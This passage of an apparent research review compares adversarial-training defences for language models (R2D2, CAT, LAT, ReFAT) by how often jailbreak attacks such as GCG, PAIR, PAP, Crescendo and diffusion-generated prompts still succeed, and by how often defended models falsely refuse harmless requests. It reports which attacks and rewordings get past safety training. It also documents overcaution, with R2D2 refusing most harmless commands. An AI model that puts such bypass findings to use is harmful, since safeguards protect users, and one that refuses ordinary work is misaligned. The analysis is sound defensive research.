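| CAT, retrained | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 47.5 | 70 | 82.5 |
| LAT, released | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 22.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| LAT, retrained | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 52.5 | 30 | 20 | 37.5 | 67.5 |

The last column is much higher than most of the others because different attacks often succeed on different requests. CAT on Llama 3 reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% and stopped AutoDAN entirely. But someone who tried every attack in the table would still have succeeded on 33 of the 40 requests, compared with 36 for the undefended model.

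### R2D2

R2D2 held up well against longer searches with GCG, the attack used in its training. Dékány and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps per request, while a typical test case in R2D2's training received about 110 steps or fewer. GCG never succeeded in their main comparison and succeeded on one of 40 requests in a separate run. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a GCG success rate of 0%. However, Dékány and colleagues used HarmBench's attack code, which has the flaw described above, so a corrected or longer search might succeed more often.

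The results for PAIR vary far more, even though every row below describes the same released model:

| Tested by | Harmful requests | PAIR's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench, 320 | 47.8% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | HarmBench, 40 | 60% in their table, 40% in their text |
| Dékány and colleagues | HarmBench, 40 | 7.5% |
| Dékány and colleagues | XSTest's unsafe questions, 40 | 87.5% |

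A range this wide can't be due to chance. Dékány and colleagues say that robustness follows similar trends on the two sets of requests, but the trends clearly differ for R2D2 and PAIR.

The 7.5% is probably low because the attack was weak rather than because the model was robust. Dékány and colleagues also tried prompts that TAP and PAIR had written against other models. TAP prompts written against undefended Zephyr worked on R2D2 for 25% of requests, while those written against R2D2 worked for only 15%. PAIR prompts written against a CAT model worked for 20%, compared with 7.5% for those written against R2D2. An attack aimed at a model ought to work at least as well as one aimed at another model, and when it does worse, it has missed some of the model's weaknesses. These differences are only four or five requests, but they fit with the much higher rate on XSTest's questions.

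R2D2 refused all 40 of those unsafe questions when Dékány and colleagues asked them plainly. When they added the PAP, TAP and PAIR attacks, at least one attempt succeeded on 95% of the questions, the same as for undefended Zephyr.

PAP was the most successful attack on R2D2 in the larger comparison, at 65%, although the HarmBench paper had reported only 24.8%. Dékány and colleagues generated ten persuasive rewordings of each request, and their figure may count an attack as successful if any of the ten worked. When Xhonneux and colleagues rewrote the HarmBench requests as polite questions, R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of them and the CAT version of Zephyr gave none. The true rates may be higher because they noticed several harmful answers that the judge had marked as safe.

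In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested R2D2's recipe instead of the released model. They kept the pool of evolving test cases but replaced GCG with the simple adaptive attack, the published method that Xhonneux and colleagues had used to test CAT. They trained three chat models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and attacked them with 12 methods on 70 harmful questions.

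The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%. The attack used in training stopped working, and AutoDAN and four suffix searches fell to nearly zero. PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time and PAP 19%. Crescendo, which takes several turns of conversation, worked almost as often as before. A low average can hide this kind of failure. For example, one attack at 80%, two at 20% and nine at zero would also average 10%.

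Wang and colleagues conclude that the training protects against prompts of a similar form but not against rewording or conversational attacks. Their experiment is limited as evidence about R2D2 because they chose models that were easy to attack and report no version trained on refusals alone. As with Zephyr, some of the improvement may come simply from teaching the models to refuse. The models are also very small by current standards, so the results may understate the weakness to conversational attacks. Across the 59 small models in the wider study, those with higher MMLU scores were better at refusing plain requests but more vulnerable to Crescendo.

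Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tuned adaptive attacks to individual models, and R2D2 was among the models they broke. This kind of result is the most damaging for a defence, and it is consistent with how easily R2D2's apparent resistance to PAIR disappeared.

### CAT

CAT trains against perturbed embeddings, so a stronger version of the same attack would perturb them for more steps or by larger amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues ran such an attack with no limit on the perturbation, and it broke every model. The later re-tests used only text attacks.

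Suffix searches provide an indirect check, and CAT does well on them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, using the corrected code from *AdversariaLLM*. They report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 39% on the undefended model to 4% for Llama 3 8B, and from 92% to 9% for Qwen2.5 14B. Dékány and colleagues tried a different suffix search, BEAST, on Zephyr, and CAT reduced its success rate from 87.5% to zero.

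CAT's robustness also generalised to two attacks that don't search for suffixes and look nothing like its training. In Dékány and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the success rate of an attack that fills the prompt with examples fell from 94% to zero. Hu and colleagues tested Best-of-N, which tries a very large number of small random changes to the prompt. Its success rate fell from 99% to zero on the same model and from 98% to 11% on Qwen2.5 14B.

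Its effect on PAIR depends on who measured it. The table shows the success rate in per cent before and after CAT.

| Tested by | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | | | 90 → 77.5 | 87.5 → 10 | |
| Yu and colleagues | 29.9 → 16.1 | | 69.7 → 45.7 | | |
| Dékány and colleagues | 67.5 → 70 | 77.5 → 75 | 95 → 80 | 97.5 → 42.5 | 82.5 → 72.5 |
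| Fu and Wang | | 41.8 → 5.0 | 56.0 → 12.2 | | |
| Hu and colleagues | 30 → 13 | | | | 45 → 14 |

On Llama 3, the reported reductions in attack success range from none to more than half. Success rates on the undefended model vary almost as widely, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. Hu and colleagues scored answers with StrongReject, while Dékány and colleagues used HarmBench's judge. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, switching between those two judges changed PAIR's success rate on undefended Llama 3 about sixfold.

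Hu and colleagues also used a modified version of CAT. They replaced its utility loss with a KL penalty and dropped the cut-offs on the other two losses, because preliminary experiments suggested this gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. To have fewer settings to tune, they limited the attack by its number of steps instead of its size. Their version may therefore be somewhat better than the original.

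Some of the variation is chance. Dékány and colleagues attacked the released CAT version of Zephyr three times with the same settings. PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the requests, and the at-least-one rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. The main comparison uses the run that was worst for CAT. In a larger, more reliable test on 240 requests, CAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 90.4% to 20.8%. The at-least-one rate, which excluded GCG and the human-written jailbreaks, was 56.2%.

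A real attacker can also rerun an attack, though, so the average over runs understates the risk to a defender. The share of those 40 requests on which at least one of the three runs succeeded can't be lower than 70%, the attack's success rate in the worst run, and is probably higher.

The numerical precision used in training may also matter. CAT normally trains with 4-bit weights, and the Zephyr model retrained this way had an at-least-one rate of 67.5%. When Dékány and colleagues trained it without this compression, the rate was 87.5% with 4-bit weights at test time and 90% without them. They compare only single training runs, so some of the gap could be noise, but the published robustness may not carry over to CAT trained at higher precision.

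#### One attack that broke nearly everything

Hu and colleagues' most successful attack uses prompts generated by a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and answers together instead of only continuing a text. The prompts read like natural requests, and the attack doesn't need the target model's gradients. Against models trained with CAT, it succeeded on 88% of requests for Llama 3 and 92% for Qwen2.5 14B.

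The at-least-one rate for CAT on Llama 3 was also 88%, so the diffusion attack succeeded on every request where any other attack did. GCG succeeded on 4% of requests, PAIR on 13%, and Best-of-N and repeated plain requests on none. Without the diffusion attack, the at-least-one rate would have been between 13% and 17%, and the same model would have appeared fairly robust.

Judge errors probably don't account for the 88%. They inflate the rate most for attacks that sample many answers, but Best-of-N and repeated plain requests also sample many answers, and both scored zero against this model.

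Hu and colleagues' test is not fully independent, because two of the paper's co-authors, Günnemann and Schwinn, also helped develop CAT. The choice of attack also favours the paper's new method, which trains on prompts from the same kind of generator. This matters when comparing the two methods, but much less when judging CAT on its own, because one successful attack is enough to show a weakness.

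#### Did CAT survive an adaptive attack?

The simple adaptive attack never succeeded against CAT on Phi-3-Mini, but Xhonneux and colleagues had not tuned it to the trained model. They also report no successes against CAT on Zephyr across 39 requests, excluding one on which the attack never finished. They don't give the attack's success rate on Zephyr without CAT for comparison.

Neither Dékány and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues repeated this test, so the zero is unconfirmed. PAIR and the diffusion attack often succeed without being tuned to CAT, so a version of this attack properly tuned to CAT would probably succeed too.

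### LAT

The evidence for LAT comes mostly from one model, the version of Llama 3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues released. In Dékány and colleagues' comparison, it did better than any other older method. GCG and AutoDAN never succeeded, and the at-least-one rate was 40%, compared with 90% for the undefended model. Their abstract gives a rate above 50% for earlier defences, which doesn't account for this result. The success rate of the attack with examples in the prompt also fell from 94% to zero, and that of BEAST fell from 12.5% to 2.5%.

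Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce this performance with the public code. When they trained Llama 3 with LAT themselves, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests. Jailbreaks written by people worked on 52.5%, about twice the rate for the released model. On Qwen2.5 14B with LAT, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests, which is better than CAT's 92.5% but still poor.

Zephyr was even harder to defend. The version with the KL penalty kept most of its MMLU score but had an at-least-one rate of 97.5%, so LAT had given it almost no protection. The version that used UltraChat answers brought the rate down to 52.5%, the lowest for any of the older methods on Zephyr. But its MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option exam. It may have given fewer harmful answers only because it had lost the ability to give useful answers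 of any kind.

Dékány and colleagues say that LAT was difficult to tune because small gains in robustness greatly reduced the model's usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues may have found better settings for Llama 3 than anyone has for other models. Either way, the released model's results are weak evidence of what a developer would get by applying LAT to another model.

Hu and colleagues' results for LAT on Llama 3 are mixed, much like those for CAT. GCG succeeded on 9% of requests, PAIR on 15% and Best-of-N on none, but the diffusion attack succeeded on 94%. As with CAT, the at-least-one rate equals the diffusion attack's rate. Without the diffusion attack, it would have been between 15% and 25%.

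None of these re-tests used a longer or stronger version of LAT's own training attack, which perturbs hidden states. The closest test was by Yu and colleagues, who set the refusal feature in the released model to its average value on harmless prompts. The model then complied with 45.0% of harmful requests, not much less than the undefended model's 53.3%. LAT's training searches for damaging changes to the hidden states at four layers, but the trained model was still vulnerable to a simple change that requires no search.

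Neither Dékány and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues designed an attack specifically against LAT. Human testing comes close to an adaptive attack because testers can adjust to each reply. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues report that people conversing with several defended models, including one trained with LAT, jailbroke them much more often than automated attacks did.

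### Why do reworded requests get through?

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation that fits most of these results. Let ℓ(x, y; θ) be the model's loss under the worst perturbation of one prompt x, where y is the answer and θ the model's parameters. A developer would like to minimise the average of this loss over the prompts that people might actually write, but can only minimise it over a training set 𝒟:

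$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

where q is the true distribution of text. Adversarial training can fall short in two ways. The attacker may fail to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, or the training prompts may be unlike those that the model later meets. CAT and LAT concentrate on the first problem. A thorough search around each HarmBench request doesn't help much with a request in another language or a very different wording, because its embeddings lie far from anything in the training set.

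This would explain why CAT and LAT resist Best-of-N, whose random changes leave the request recognisable, but fail against the diffusion prompts, which are entirely new requests. It also fits Dékány and colleagues' results for PAP, TAP and PAIR.

Dékány and colleagues' transfer experiment further suggests that CAT models share weaknesses. TAP prompts written against the CAT version of Zephyr worked on the CAT version of Llama 3 for 47.5% of requests, nearly as often as TAP prompts written for that Llama 3 model, at 50%. PAIR prompts written against the same Zephyr model worked on the Llama 3 model for 45%. The two CAT models have different base models but were trained on the same harmful requests, so a shared gap in the training data is a plausible cause.

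The same prompts worked on undefended Llama 3 only 22.5% of the time, for both TAP and PAIR. CAT therefore made Llama 3 about twice as vulnerable to prompts written to attack another CAT model. The test used only 40 requests and needs repeating, but the result is a practical concern because anyone can download a released CAT model and develop attacks on it.

Rewording is not the whole explanation, because human-written jailbreaks worked on only 5% of requests against the CAT version of Llama 3 but on 25% against the released LAT model, even though both methods trained on a fixed set of harmful requests. The loss functions and the choice of layers to perturb must matter as well, and Hu and colleagues' account barely covers either.

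### ReFAT

The two broadest re-tests, by Dékány and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, don't test ReFAT, though Hu and colleagues cite it. ReFAT has no official implementation, which makes outside testing harder and led Coalson and Hong to exclude it from their experiments. Brugere and colleagues retrained it, but to compare it with their own method rather than to look for new ways to break it.

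None of the evaluations discussed here is an independent adaptive test of ReFAT. Its developers attacked the model's hidden states only by removing the refusal feature, as they had in training. An adaptive attacker could search for a more damaging change to the hidden states, remove several refusal directions at once, or start from Wollschläger and colleagues' suffixes, which suppress a different direction.

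The low success rates that Yu and colleagues report for text attacks on ReFAT are only modestly reassuring. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 13.3% of requests and PAIR on 11.5%. Hu and colleagues tested CAT on the same base model and found rates that look at least as good, 4% for GCG and 13% for PAIR, but another attack succeeded on 88% of requests. ReFAT trains on a different kind of perturbation and might do better, but it also learns from a fixed set of harmful requests, so there is no strong reason to assume it would.

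## Why did R2D2 refuse ordinary harmless requests?

R2D2 probably learned to refuse commands as well as harmful content, because nearly all the harmful requests in its training were commands. When Xhonneux and colleagues compared R2D2 with their own methods, they found that it refused more than half of a set of harmless commands such as "Tell me a story". They also found that the usual tests of a model's usefulness could easily miss this problem, because most leave out the chat template.

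### What does a chat template do?

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. The chat template adds markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Users don't normally see these markers because the chat software adds them to every message.

The markers matter because developers use them in nearly every example when they train a model on conversations. The model therefore learns to associate them with the habits it picks up from those examples, including refusal. Without them, a request looks more like a passage from a web page, and the model is more likely to continue it. The effect can be large. On *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how often models refuse unsafe requests, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 14% of requests in the normal setup and 44% with an incorrect template.

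### How could a model that refuses so much still score well?

According to Xhonneux and colleagues, earlier work tested safety with the chat template and usefulness without it. MMLU and ARC, a multiple-choice science exam, are normally run without the template. But a chatbot uses it for every message, harmful or not, so a model could refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on these tests. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly above the 60.3% for Zephyr 7B, the closest undefended model.

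The scoring method can also hide refusals. ARC's standard scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of starting its reply with a refusal, a 2% chance of giving the correct answer and a smaller chance of giving each wrong one. It gets full marks for that question, although a user would almost always see a refusal.

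Xhonneux and colleagues used the template for only two of the usefulness tests in their main results, MT-Bench and a new test described below. They therefore ran MMLU again with the template, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects, and counted the refusals. Zephyr refused none of the 5,700 questions, R2D2 refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. They seem to have counted replies containing the word "sorry", so they would have missed refusals without it.

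*MIXAT* provides a second comparison, using MMLU scores instead of refusals:

| MMLU score | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| with CAT | 54.8 | 55.2 |
| R2D2 | 56.1 | 47.8 |

R2D2 did as well as Zephyr on exam questions without the chat template, but about 8 points worse with it. Refusals probably explain less than half of this gap. R2D2 refused 5.4% of the questions in Xhonneux and colleagues' test, and if it would otherwise have answered 56% of those correctly, refusing them would lower its score by about 3 points. So it seems to have become worse at answering exam questions in a chat, as well as refusing some.

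### The HARMLESS test

Xhonneux and colleagues measured false refusals directly with HARMLESS, a set of 40 harmless requests they wrote in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones. The requests include explaining photosynthesis, describing the history of a coastal town and giving instructions for knitting a scarf. All 40 are commands that begin with "tell", "write", "give", "describe" or "explain". The researchers used each model's chat template and checked the replies by hand.

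The table shows these results, the MMLU refusals, and the results of a test of politely worded harmful requests, discussed below. For Llama 2, Xhonneux and colleagues report only the HARMLESS results.

| Model | HARMLESS requests answered (%) | MMLU questions refused, of 5,700 | Polite harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 0 | 52.5 |
| with CAT | 99 | 217 | 0 |
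| R2D2 | 42.5 | 308 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.5 | 0 | 25 |
| with CAT | 65 | 20 | 10 |
| with CAPO | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| with CAT | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| with CAPO | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 0 | 42.5 |
| with CAT | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 97.5 | | |
| with CAT | 95 | | |

R2D2 answered 17 of the 40 requests, while Zephyr answered all of them. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for R2D2's answer rate runs from about 29% to 58%, but even the upper end is far below Zephyr's 100%.

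The figure of 99% for Zephyr with CAT must be an error, since each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points. The true score is probably 97.5% or 100%. In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues later tested the released model and got 97.5%.

A more serious concern is that Xhonneux and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They had also chatted with R2D2 and noticed that it refused commands before they wrote a test made up only of commands. The 42.5% therefore doesn't show how often R2D2 would answer an ordinary user, who would phrase requests in many different ways. But the prompts are public, and when Dékány and colleagues repeated the test, R2D2 answered only 30% of the requests, compared with 100% for Zephyr. They too were promoting their own method, but they had no reason to favour CAT. Their lower figure may reflect a different way of counting refusals, or the 4-bit precision at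 which they normally ran the models.

*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) combines HARMLESS with 119 prompts from UltraChat. The larger test would have roughly half the sampling error, but it would be less demanding for R2D2 and CAT because both used UltraChat as their benign training data.

### Did R2D2 learn to refuse commands?

Xhonneux and colleagues attribute the refusals to the wording of the training data. HarmBench and AdvBench mostly use commands, so a model trained on them can reduce its loss by becoming more likely to refuse any command. The utility loss counteracts this only if the benign data contain enough harmless commands.

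Suppose the training data contain 100 harmful requests and 700 benign ones, the ratio Xhonneux and colleagues give for R2D2 and used for CAT. If 95 of the harmful requests and 140 of the benign ones are commands, then about 40% of the commands are harmful (95 out of 235). Of the other 565 requests, five are harmful, or about 1%. Whether a request is a command would then be a strong clue to whether it is harmful, even though most commands are harmless. Xhonneux and colleagues don't report how many of UltraChat's prompts are commands, so the actual clue could be stronger or weaker.

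R2D2's harmful training requests also carried suffixes found by GCG, which were an even better clue that it should refuse. But a model that refused only requests with these suffixes would have answered ordinary harmless requests, which don't have them, so R2D2 must have learned to respond to something else as well.

The most direct evidence that wording caused these refusals comes from rewording requests without changing their topic. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when Xhonneux and colleagues politely asked whether it could tell them one. It also refused a harmful command but answered the same request when it was phrased as a polite question. These are single examples, but the test of politely reworded HarmBench requests mentioned earlier also suggests that wording mattered. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 5 of the 40 reworded requests (12.5%), although GCG had succeeded on none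 of the 40 requests that Xhonneux and colleagues tried.

Harmful commands without any attack are a fairer baseline than GCG, because R2D2 was trained against GCG and may have learned to refuse any request with a suffix. The published results for this baseline differ. Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 gave harmful answers to 1.3% of standalone requests, while Dékány and colleagues report 7.5% on their 40 requests. Polite wording made R2D2 about ten times as likely to comply if the baseline is 1.3%, but if it is 7.5%, polite wording added only two harmful answers in 40, which could easily be chance.

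The table puts R2D2's results for the two kinds of wording together:

| Requests that R2D2 answered | Command | Polite question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30% or 42.5% | yes, in the one published example |
| Harmful | 1.3% or 7.5% | 12.5% |

R2D2 responds to the content of a request as well as its wording. It answered harmless commands far more often than harmful ones, and undefended Zephyr gave harmful answers to 52.5% of the polite requests, about four times R2D2's rate. Still, phrasing a request as a command seems to make R2D2 more likely to refuse. The obvious missing test is to reword every HARMLESS request as a polite question. If R2D2 then answered nearly all 40, that would be strong evidence for this explanation.

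R2D2's MT-Bench score gives some indirect support to the explanation based on wording. MT-Bench uses the chat template, yet R2D2 scored 5.74 out of 10 in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. If a refusal scores 1 and R2D2 had refused 57.5% of the questions, as it did on HARMLESS, its other answers would have had to average about 12, which is above the maximum. It must therefore have refused far fewer MT-Bench questions. Xhonneux and colleagues also attribute this to wording, because a model that refuses mainly one style of request can still look useful on a test written in other styles. But the score counts against their stronger claim that R2D2 can't be both robust and reasonably useful with the same template setting. Its usefulness in a chat seems to depend heavily on how people phrase their requests.

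*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that superficial features of a prompt can also trigger refusals in other language models, so sensitivity to wording is not unique to adversarial training.

### Did other adversarially trained models have the same problem?

CAT reduced the share of HARMLESS requests that Phi-3-Mini answered from 97.5% to 65%, while CAPO reduced it only to 90%. The gap between the two is 10 requests out of 40, which is unlikely to be chance. It is also surprising, because CAT trains on seven benign UltraChat conversations for every harmful request and CAPO uses no benign data. Those conversations evidently weren't enough to stop CAT from making Phi-3-Mini refuse harmless commands.

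CAPO's loss, which stops pushing the model toward refusal once the refusal has gained a fixed margin, may explain part of the difference. But the attacks also differed in strength. Xhonneux and colleagues list a maximum perturbation of 0.3 for Phi-3-Mini with CAT and 0.05 with CAPO. Gemma 2B also had a maximum of 0.3 with CAT and still answered every request, so a strong attack doesn't always cause refusals.

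The results in *MIXAT* vary just as much between models. The undefended models answered every HARMLESS request, and the table shows what happened after training:

| Model | Training | HARMLESS requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | LAT with KL penalty | 95 |
| Zephyr 7B | LAT with UltraChat answers | 45 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT, released model | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT, retrained | 97.5 |
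| Llama 3.1 8B | CAT | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | LAT | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 92.5 |

The 45% for Zephyr is hard to interpret because that model also fell below random guessing on MMLU. Llama 3 with CAT is a clearer case of false refusals, since it kept most of its MMLU score but answered only 26 of the 40 requests. Llama 3.1 with CAT answered 36. A method that causes few false refusals in one model may therefore cause many in another, even a closely related one.

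Sentence form doesn't explain every false refusal either. Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all the HARMLESS commands but refused 217 MMLU questions, which are exam questions. Phi-3-Mini with CAT refused 14 of the 40 commands but only 20 of the 5,700 exam questions. Zephyr may have been reacting to the subject matter. Xhonneux and colleagues give only total refusals, so we can't tell whether the refusals were concentrated in subjects such as medicine or law. Harmless questions with alarming words test this explanation better, and the released CAT version of Zephyr refused about half of those in XSTest.

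## How often do the trained models refuse benign prompts that look harmful?

Published refusal rates range from almost zero to two-thirds. In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues tested models trained with R2D2, CAT and LAT on all 250 of XSTest's safe questions. R2D2 refused 66% of them and the CAT models between 27% and 58%, while the undefended models refused at most 6%. Yu and colleagues report much smaller increases for these methods, and hardly any for their own method, ReFAT. Their results are useful because they include refusal training without an attacker, but their test probably missed many refusals.

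### What does refusal training cost without an attacker?

Yu and colleagues tested each model on 100 XSTest prompts. The table shows the percentage that each one answered.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 97.2 | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| Refusal training | 96.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 90.2 | 80.0 | |
| CAT | 96.6 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| LAT | 98.0 | | |
| ReFAT | 97.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 |

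Refusal training alone lowered Mistral's score by 4.0 points. R2D2 lowered it by 12.4 points, 8.4 more than refusal training alone, and CAT lowered it by 8.8 points, 4.8 more. ReFAT scored the same as refusal training, so removing the refusal feature during training did not measurably lower the score further.

Refusal training lowered the other two models' scores by only 0.8 points each. R2D2 lowered Llama 3's score by a further 6.2 points, while CAT and ReFAT gave scores within 1.2 points of those from refusal training on both models.

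This subtraction isolates the attacker's effect only for ReFAT, because the attacker is the sole difference between ReFAT and refusal training. R2D2 and CAT also have an away loss, which the refusal training in this experiment lacks, so their extra 8.4 and 4.8 points on Mistral are the combined effect of the attacker and the away loss.

### How large must a difference be to mean anything?

If a model answers a share p of n prompts, the standard error of that share is

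$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 prompts and a share near 90%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 4.2 points if the two samples are independent.

The samples are probably not independent, because every model presumably got the same prompts. Let b be the number of prompts that only the first model answers and c the number that only the second answers. The difference is then (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

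$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Mistral trained with R2D2 refused about 8 more prompts than Mistral with refusal training. If the R2D2 model refused every prompt the other model refused, plus 8 more, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points and the gap is about three standard errors. If the two models' refusals were unrelated, the standard error is 5.1 points and the gap is only 1.6 standard errors. Yu and colleagues publish only totals, so the standard error could be anywhere between these two values.

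If the numbers of prompts two models refuse differ by fewer than six, the difference can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, however the refusals overlap. If two models are equally likely to refuse and disagree on five prompts, the same model will be the one refusing all five about 6% of the time. With six prompts, that falls to 3%.

R2D2 lost at least six points on both Llama 3 and Mistral, compared with either the undefended model or refusal training. CAT lost at least six points only on Mistral, and only compared with the undefended model. Every other loss in the table could easily be due to chance, including the 4.0 points Mistral lost with refusal training.

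Averaged over the models, R2D2 scored 7.3 points below refusal training, with a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the samples as independent. ReFAT scored half a point above refusal training, with a standard error of 2.3 points. ReFAT's attacker may therefore have added no false refusals on this test, but an increase of up to about 4 points would also fit the data.

These calculations account only for the choice of prompts, but randomness in training also affects the results. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with their own method three times, changing only the random seed. The three models answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the same 250 questions. The standard deviation is 12.8 points, larger than any loss in the table above. Yu and colleagues give a single score for each method and model, so the table doesn't show how much their results would vary between training runs.

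Other methods may be more stable. The four CAT versions of Zephyr in *MIXAT* were trained with somewhat different settings, and all answered between 45.6% and 50.8% of the questions.

### Did the models train on similar prompts?

ReFAT's training data included 150 XSTest prompts with helpful answers, and Yu and colleagues tested the model on 100 others. A random split would put about 15 examples of each of XSTest's ten types of safe question in training and 10 in the test. The model had therefore been trained on prompts similar to nearly every test prompt, so its score is weak evidence of how it would respond to benign prompts that look harmful in other ways.

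Hu and colleagues raise this objection to circuit breakers, another defence whose training data included XSTest. They attribute its good XSTest score to that training and don't consider the score comparable with those of other methods.

Most of the methods compared with ReFAT probably had the same advantage. Yu and colleagues say in their appendix that they trained R2D2 and CAT on the same refusal and utility data as ReFAT. They don't name XSTest there, but in the main text they describe its prompts as part of the training data. Refusal training probably used them as well. If so, the comparison between these methods is fair, but all of them would probably have refused more benign prompts that look harmful if they hadn't been trained on XSTest examples.

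LAT is the exception, because Yu and colleagues didn't retrain it and Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it with only UltraChat as benign data. Its score of 98.0% therefore can't be due to training on XSTest.

The 100 test prompts were almost certainly all safe, though the paper doesn't state this. The 150 training prompts and 100 test prompts add up to 250, the number of safe questions in XSTest. Undefended Llama 3 also complied with 97.2% of the test set, which would be very unlikely if many of the prompts were unsafe, because it gave harmful answers to only 10.4% of plain harmful requests.

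The scores give a small reason to doubt the number of prompts. Averaging three yes-or-no judges over 100 prompts should give multiples of a third of a point, and figures such as 97.2 and 96.4 don't fit. Eleven of the fifteen scores are multiples of 0.4, the step size for 250 prompts, when chance would produce about four. If some scores do cover all 250 prompts, they include the 150 used in training. But five answers to each of 100 prompts would also explain most of the figures, as would a judge that gives graded scores, so the scores alone don't establish how many prompts were used.

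### The LAT team's own test

Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write benign requests in the same style as their harmful ones, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase. The table shows the percentage of requests answered, with standard errors over three training runs.

| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 97.6 | 100 |
| Refusal training | 93.6 ± 3.5 | 100 |
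| R2D2 | 93.8 ± 2.1 | |
| Perturbed embeddings | 94.4 ± 2.8 | |
| Perturbed embeddings and LAT | 96.2 ± 1.6 | 99.8 |

Refusal training in this experiment includes an away loss, so it is a better control for the attacker than the one in the ReFAT paper. On Llama 2, refusal training alone lowered the score by 4.0 points, and every version with an attacker did at least as well, so the whole drop could come from refusal training. LAT scored 2.6 points higher than refusal training, but the standard error is nearly 4, so these results don't establish that the attacker reduced false refusals.

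The standard error of 3.5 points for refusal training corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs, so a model's rate of false refusals can evidently vary a lot from one run to the next even without an attacker.

This test is much easier than XSTest. GPT-4's requests match the style of harmful requests, but they don't necessarily contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects. In that respect they are closer to those in the HARMLESS test, where the released Llama 3 model with LAT answered every request. Detecting refusals by matching stock phrases can also miss some, as Röttger and colleagues found with XSTest.

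### Results on all 250 safe questions

Dékány and colleagues ran the full set of safe XSTest questions on more models. Their table also covers models that other teams had released, and the percentages answered are much lower:

| Model | Undefended | R2D2 | CAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8 | 33.6 (released) | 50.8 (released), 50.0 (retrained) | 93.2 (KL penalty), 38.4 (UltraChat answers) |
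| Llama 3 8B | 98.0 | | 48.4 | 63.6 (released), 84.4 (retrained) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4 | | 73.2 | |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2 | | 68.8 | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2 | | 52.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8 | | 42.0 | |

With 250 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so sampling error can't explain most of these losses. The losses are also generally too large to be explained by differences between training runs, at least for CAT, which lowered the scores of six base models by between 21 and 57 points. Larger models did no better, and Qwen2.5 32B refused more than any other CAT model.

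R2D2 refused 166 of the 250 questions, while Zephyr refused only 3. As before, Zephyr is an imperfect baseline for R2D2, but the gap of 65 percentage points is far too large for that to matter much. R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse commands, but XSTest's prompts are questions, so it must also react to alarming words or subjects.

A developer needs both kinds of test to measure false refusals. The released CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of the HARMLESS requests but refused 123 of the 250 XSTest questions, so a developer who ran only the first test would conclude that CAT had caused almost no false refusals.

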